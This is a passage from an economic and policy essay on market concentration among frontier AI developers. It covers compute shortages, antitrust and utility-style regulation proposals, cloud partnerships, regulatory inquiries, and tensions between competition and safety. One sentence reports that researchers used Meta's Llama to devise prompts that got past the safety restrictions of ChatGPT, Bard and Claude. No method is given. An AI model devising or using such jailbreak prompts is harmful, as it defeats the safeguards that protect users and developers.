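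A shortage of chips can both limit concentration and increase it. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. While that continues, no single developer can serve everyone, so customers the leader turns away will look elsewhere. But a shortage also favours whoever can pay most for chips. Dylan Patel, who helped publish the Google memo in 2023, argued in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dylan Patel* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI would control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. If he is right, the number of frontier developers could fall even if training stays affordable.

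### Predictions and evidence

| Prediction or mechanism | Evidence | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One or a few producers at the frontier | Five labs close together in 2024 (Korinek and Vipra); Anthropic and OpenAI about level in November 2026 | A few, not one |
| Strong competition among less capable models | 47 developers, up from 9 (OECD); open-weight models about 90% cheaper (Demirer and colleagues) | Confirmed |
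| Customers pay for better models | Average price per token steady as quality rose, but little use of the very best (Demirer and colleagues) | Partly confirmed |
| Leaders can set prices for the best models | Prices near running costs in 2024 (Korinek and Vipra); closed models much dearer than open-weight ones in 2025 (Demirer and colleagues) | Unclear |
| The market may tip to one firm | Frequent changes of leader, but no new closed developers on OpenRouter from April to December 2025 (Demirer and colleagues) | Not so far |
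| Rising training costs may force developers out | Most 2026 Claude models under 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan); rapid growth in spending on AI | Weaker than expected; total research costs uncertain |
| The feedback loop may widen the leader's advantage | No lasting gap between the best public models; stronger models unreleased (机器之心) | Not visible in public models |
| Scarce inputs favour large companies | Nvidia at 90% and three cloud companies at 74% in 2023 (OECD); demand outgrowing capacity (Sevilla) | Supported, though the shares are old |

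## What should governments do, and what have they done?

Vipra and Korinek proposed antitrust action to keep the frontier open to competition and utility-style regulation of the companies that lead it. Neither would require officials to decide how many developers there should be.

### Keeping the market open

Vipra and Korinek worry most about vertical integration, in which firms at different stages of production are joined by ownership or contract. They want merger authorities to ask, when a cloud company buys a model developer, whether rivals will pay more for computing power and whether some of the developer's customers will get favoured treatment. They also want authorities to have stronger powers to block harmful acquisitions in advance, because if a court undoes a merger years later, the buyer may already have absorbed the other company's technology.

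Contracts can have similar effects, so Vipra and Korinek would apply the same scrutiny to exclusive cloud deals and preferential early access. A head start of a few months can be valuable in a fast-moving market, and Vipra and Korinek are especially suspicious when the recipient has financial ties to the developer. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let a few companies build products on it, including Duolingo, Morgan Stanley and the payments company Stripe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested early in Stripe.

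Pricing below cost is harder to police. In 2023 several companies offered their chatbots for free, which could have been meant to drive out rivals or just to find customers. In several jurisdictions, pricing below cost is illegal only as part of a plan to eliminate competition, which is difficult to prove. Vipra and Korinek suggest that authorities regularly collect cost data from developers as a first step. They would also restrict contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

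Vipra and Korinek treat break-ups as a last resort, modelled on the division of the American telephone company AT&T. One version would bar investors in frontier developers from investing in computing power or search. If applied strictly, this rule would presumably force Google to part with its AI lab.

### Treating developers like utilities

The second part of the strategy deals with companies that remain powerful even in an open market. Vipra and Korinek suggest mandatory codes of conduct, or licences that a developer could lose if its models caused certain harms. The conditions could cover reliability, privacy, safety audits and the ability to switch easily between models. They also suggest that frontier developers could have to spend proportionally on safety research, much as large banks must hold capital in proportion to their risks.

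Under the equal-access principle in American utility law, power companies may not charge similar customers different prices for the same service without good reason. Vipra and Korinek would apply this principle to frontier models because a company that cannot use them might be unable to compete. They also want the same professional and liability rules for AI as for people, so that an AI financial adviser, for example, would have to meet the same standards as a human one.

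Vipra and Korinek are much less sure about price caps. A regulator may not know a developer's costs and has no obvious way to choose a fair rate of return, and a cap may weaken the developer's incentive to reduce costs. In the earlier example of a model that costs $1 billion to train and $1 per unit to serve, a cap of $2 exactly covers costs if customers buy a billion units. If they buy half a billion, the developer loses $500 million, and if they buy ten billion, it makes a profit of $9 billion. The regulator therefore has to forecast demand for a product that may be obsolete within a year.

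A cap on profits brings other problems. If the regulator allows a 10% return on investment, a developer can double its permitted profit by spending $2 billion on training instead of $1 billion, even if the model is hardly better. If political pressure pushes the return too low, the developer may invest too little or let quality decline. Costs also change quickly. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index has roughly halved each year, so a price cap set at today's market price would be about twice the market price a year from now.

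The two parts of the strategy can also conflict. An audit or a licence application may cost a start-up nearly as much as it costs Google, so safety and quality rules add to the fixed costs that favour large companies. Vipra and Korinek acknowledge this and leave antitrust authorities to make up for it, but don't explain how.

### The softer advice of the revision

When rivals caught up with OpenAI, Korinek and Vipra shifted their attention to forces that might later tip the market toward monopoly. They suggest public datasets and, in some cases, compulsory data sharing to counter data feedback. Data sharing conflicts with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restrict transfers of personal data between companies. They also suggest common technical standards and services that offer several companies' models for one flat fee, to make switching easier.

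Vipra and Korinek's answer to the intelligence feedback loop is more radical. Governments could require leading labs to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. This would help competitors catch up but would also reduce the reward for making a discovery.

Korinek and Vipra are otherwise more cautious. They no longer recommend break-ups or price caps, though they keep equal access as a lesson from utility law, and they mostly describe what authorities "may want to" consider. They also warn that regulators who acted too late against digital platforms could now fight "the previous war". Their caution was a reasonable response to falling prices and rapid entry, but it gives governments little guidance on when to intervene.

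### What the partnerships do

Model developers integrate "upstream" when they join with suppliers of chips, cloud computing or data, and "downstream" when they move into the products that use their models. Google does both. It designs chips and builds its Gemini models into Gmail and search. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on contracts and investments from larger companies.

Integration can benefit customers by removing a double markup. Suppose a model costs its developer $4 a month per user, and an application built on it attracts 12 − p million users at a monthly price of p dollars. If the developer and the application company are separate monopolists, the developer charges the application company $8 per user, and the application company charges users $10. Two million people subscribe, and the companies earn a combined $12 million a month. A merged company would charge users $8, attract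 four million of them and earn $16 million. Korinek and Vipra add that integrated companies may find it easier to control quality, and that integration gives partners who depend on each other's specialised equipment less opportunity to exploit each other.

The risk is that the merged company refuses to supply competing applications or serves them badly. A developer that faces strong competition can do little harm this way, because its customers can go elsewhere. It also has little markup to remove, so both the benefits and the risks of integration grow with its market power.

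Microsoft and OpenAI show how much such ties can change. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, which was developing its own models, could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI won the right to use other clouds in 2025. It can now also sell all its products through any cloud provider, under new terms set out in April 2026 in OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and a major shareholder, and has a non-exclusive licence to its models until 2032. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

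The companies still depend on each other financially. In the Chinese news report *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, 陆 (2026) estimated that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, perhaps 70% of its AI revenue. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic.

Amazon has stakes in both leading independent developers. It had put $8 billion into Anthropic before announcing another $5 billion in April 2026, with up to $20 billion more to follow. In return, Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years. Amazon also announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI. As part of that relationship, it became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). So exclusive deals still exist, though this one covers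 a single product. Google both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, and became its preferred cloud provider in 2023.

Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection AI resembled a takeover. Microsoft hired the start-up's founders and most of its staff, and paid Inflection $650 million to license its technology. Inflection remained a company, but Microsoft had acquired most of what made it a potential competitor. Such deals raise the question of whether merger law applies when a company hires a start-up's staff and licenses its technology instead of buying it.

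### Should regulators step in?

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that application companies need protection now. Asad Ramzanali directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, and Tom Wheeler is a former chairman of the American telecommunications regulator. They want to bar model providers from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. Providers could not cut off a customer for competing with them, or use that customer's data to copy its product.

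Their main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that depended partly on Anthropic's models. In mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic, which also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code, cut off Windsurf's access. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company about to join a rival. The case shows that a supplier can suddenly withdraw a product another business depends on. It is less clear that the decision was unjust, since many companies would hesitate to supply their best technology to a direct competitor.

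The word "unjust" in the proposal is hard to define. When chips are scarce, a provider has to serve some customers last. Equal prices may not be enough either. Suppose a provider charges every application company $20 a month per user for its model and sells its own coding tool for $20. A competitor that matches that price has no money left for its other costs. To prevent this, a regulator would have to examine whether the provider's own tool covers its costs, which raises the same problem that makes price caps so hard to set. Still, a ban on sudden cut-offs would be far easier to enforce than a cap.

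By contrast, the law professor Jonathan Barnett argues in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026) that the ties between large technology companies and developers are an efficient division of labour. The companies supply money and computing power, and the developers supply new ideas. Without Microsoft, OpenAI might have remained a little-known start-up, because ordinary venture capitalists might have refused to take such an expensive risk. A critic of the partnership should therefore show how else OpenAI could have entered the market so quickly.

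Barnett accepts that integration can do harm when it shuts out rivals that are at least as efficient. In the 1990s, Microsoft gave away a browser with Windows and obstructed distribution of Netscape's competing browser. He sees nothing similar in AI, because developers usually work with several large companies and those companies invest widely. He counts 648 stakes that 13 large technology firms took in AI companies between July 2019 and December 2025, mostly in makers of applications and tools.

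This is good evidence that Microsoft has not tied OpenAI exclusively to itself. But the partnership became less exclusive while regulators were investigating it, so the investigations may be part of the reason. The number of stakes is also a poor measure of control, since one contract for scarce computing power can matter more than a hundred small investments. And xAI reached the frontier without the backing of a large cloud company, although it needed the backing of one of the world's richest men.

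Goldstein and Salib recommend that governments do nothing for now, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. They rely on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. As Goldstein and Salib describe that work, innovation is greatest when companies face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from their improvements. They think the AI market may be close to that level of competition, because a leading lab earns high profits for a few months before cheaper models catch up.

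Goldstein and Salib are most critical of utility regulation, in which a government typically accepts a single supplier and sets its prices and standards. Officials would then have to judge which research is promising, even though the best experts disagree. Goldstein and Salib would rather have many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. Their argument is strong against price control but weaker against safety audits or equal access, which do not require a government to choose a technology or protect a monopolist. They also set aside vertical integration to concentrate on the market for models, so their advice does not address Ramzanali and Wheeler's complaint about what happens to application companies.

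### Many inquiries, few remedies

In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US Department of Justice, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority and the EU's competition commissioner issued a joint statement on AI. They raised concerns about control of scarce inputs, the spread of market power into AI, and partnerships that might reduce competition. The statement created no new obligations. Several of the authorities were already investigating particular deals, and Barnett lists their actions up to December 2025.

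| Subject | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff | EU | Closed in September 2024 |
| Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff | Germany | Could count as a merger, but fell below the national turnover threshold |
| Amazon's investment in Anthropic | UK | Closed in September 2024 |
| Alphabet's investment in Anthropic | UK | Closed because it was not a reportable merger |
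| Microsoft's bundling of AI and cloud services | US (FTC) | Investigation reported in December 2024 |
| Google's investments in AI developers | US (Department of Justice) | Asked a court to make Google sell them, then sought only advance notice of new ones |

None of these actions had forced a company to end or change an AI partnership by the end of 2025. The German decision may matter most for later cases, because under it hiring a company's team can count as a merger if the company is large enough. Closing an inquiry on such grounds doesn't show that a deal was harmless, since merger law may simply not have covered it.

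The clearest binding remedy came from the Department of Justice's case over Google's search monopoly. In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, barred Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its AI app, Gemini. The court imposed the order because of Google's conduct in search, so it sets no general rule for model developers.

The EU has a more direct tool in the Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on large platforms, or "gatekeepers", including limits on favouring their own products and on combining data from different services. Gatekeepers such as Google and Meta must follow these rules in the services that the European Commission has designated. But the Act does not cover model developers as such, and Ramzanali and Wheeler reported in May 2026 that the Commission had recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services. Even if the Act were extended, a company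 would normally have to meet the gatekeeper criteria for three years first, while GPT-4's lead over its competitors lasted about one year.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is closer to the second part of Vipra and Korinek's strategy. It requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose more about what their models can and cannot do. Vipra and Korinek think this requirement could both help smaller competitors and burden them with paperwork. They also warn that heavy regulation may lead foreign companies to release their models late in Europe, as Google and Anthropic had already done.

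### When competition and safety conflict

Competition can make AI more dangerous. A lab that fears losing its lead may test its models less, and a government can monitor a few developers more easily than many. Vipra and Korinek write that a monopoly by a responsible developer would be preferable to "breakneck competition", because society would have more time to prepare. Openly published models help competitors but may also help attackers. Researchers used Meta's first Llama model to devise prompts that got around the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

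Concentration also has dangers. A company with monopoly profits can buy more chips, hire more researchers and perhaps build dangerous models sooner. It can also afford more lobbying, and may persuade governments to adopt rules that burden newcomers more than itself. If most of the economy runs on one model, a single fault in that model could spread everywhere. Vipra and Korinek conclude that governments need both competition policy and safety rules. In their revision, they add that if AI poses severe risks, governments may have to sacrifice some competition for safety.

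Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos models illustrates this conflict. Limiting a model with dangerous hacking abilities to selected companies gives defenders time to repair their software. But it is also the kind of preferential access that Vipra and Korinek want regulators to examine, and the opposite of the quick access for outsiders they later suggested. A regulator could allow such releases but require the developer to publish its selection criteria, admit any company that meets them, and set a date for reviewing the restriction. The safety argument would look weaker if the chosen companies were mostly the developer's investors or largest customers.

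A much broader restraint would be an agreement among labs to limit their models' capabilities until they have adequate safeguards. In competition law terms, rivals would be agreeing to hold back the quality of their products. This might prevent a disaster, but it would also spare the labs the expense of trying to outdo one another.

American antitrust law has no general exception for agreements that promote safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. EU law is somewhat more flexible, because it can exempt an agreement that benefits consumers, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Labs probably face less legal risk if they share research on testing or publish separate safety commitments than if they jointly decide when to release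 a model or how capable it may be.

Vipra and Korinek anticipated this problem in 2023 and asked competition authorities to explain which safety agreements they would permit, including voluntary goals and non-binding commitments. They pointed out that companies had run into legal trouble over agreements to protect the environment, and warned that labs that evaluate one another's models could agree to be lenient. Barnett describes a procedure that might help, in which American authorities in the late 1990s reviewed companies' plans to license patents jointly and issued letters that in effect cleared them in advance. Labs could ask for a similar review of a capability limit.

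A limit set by law would be legally safer for the labs, since they would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement among themselves. It could help or hurt competition, depending on its design. If the leading labs had to wait at each limit, the others would have time to catch up. But if proving that a model is safe cost hundreds of millions of dollars, only the largest companies could afford to go past the limit.
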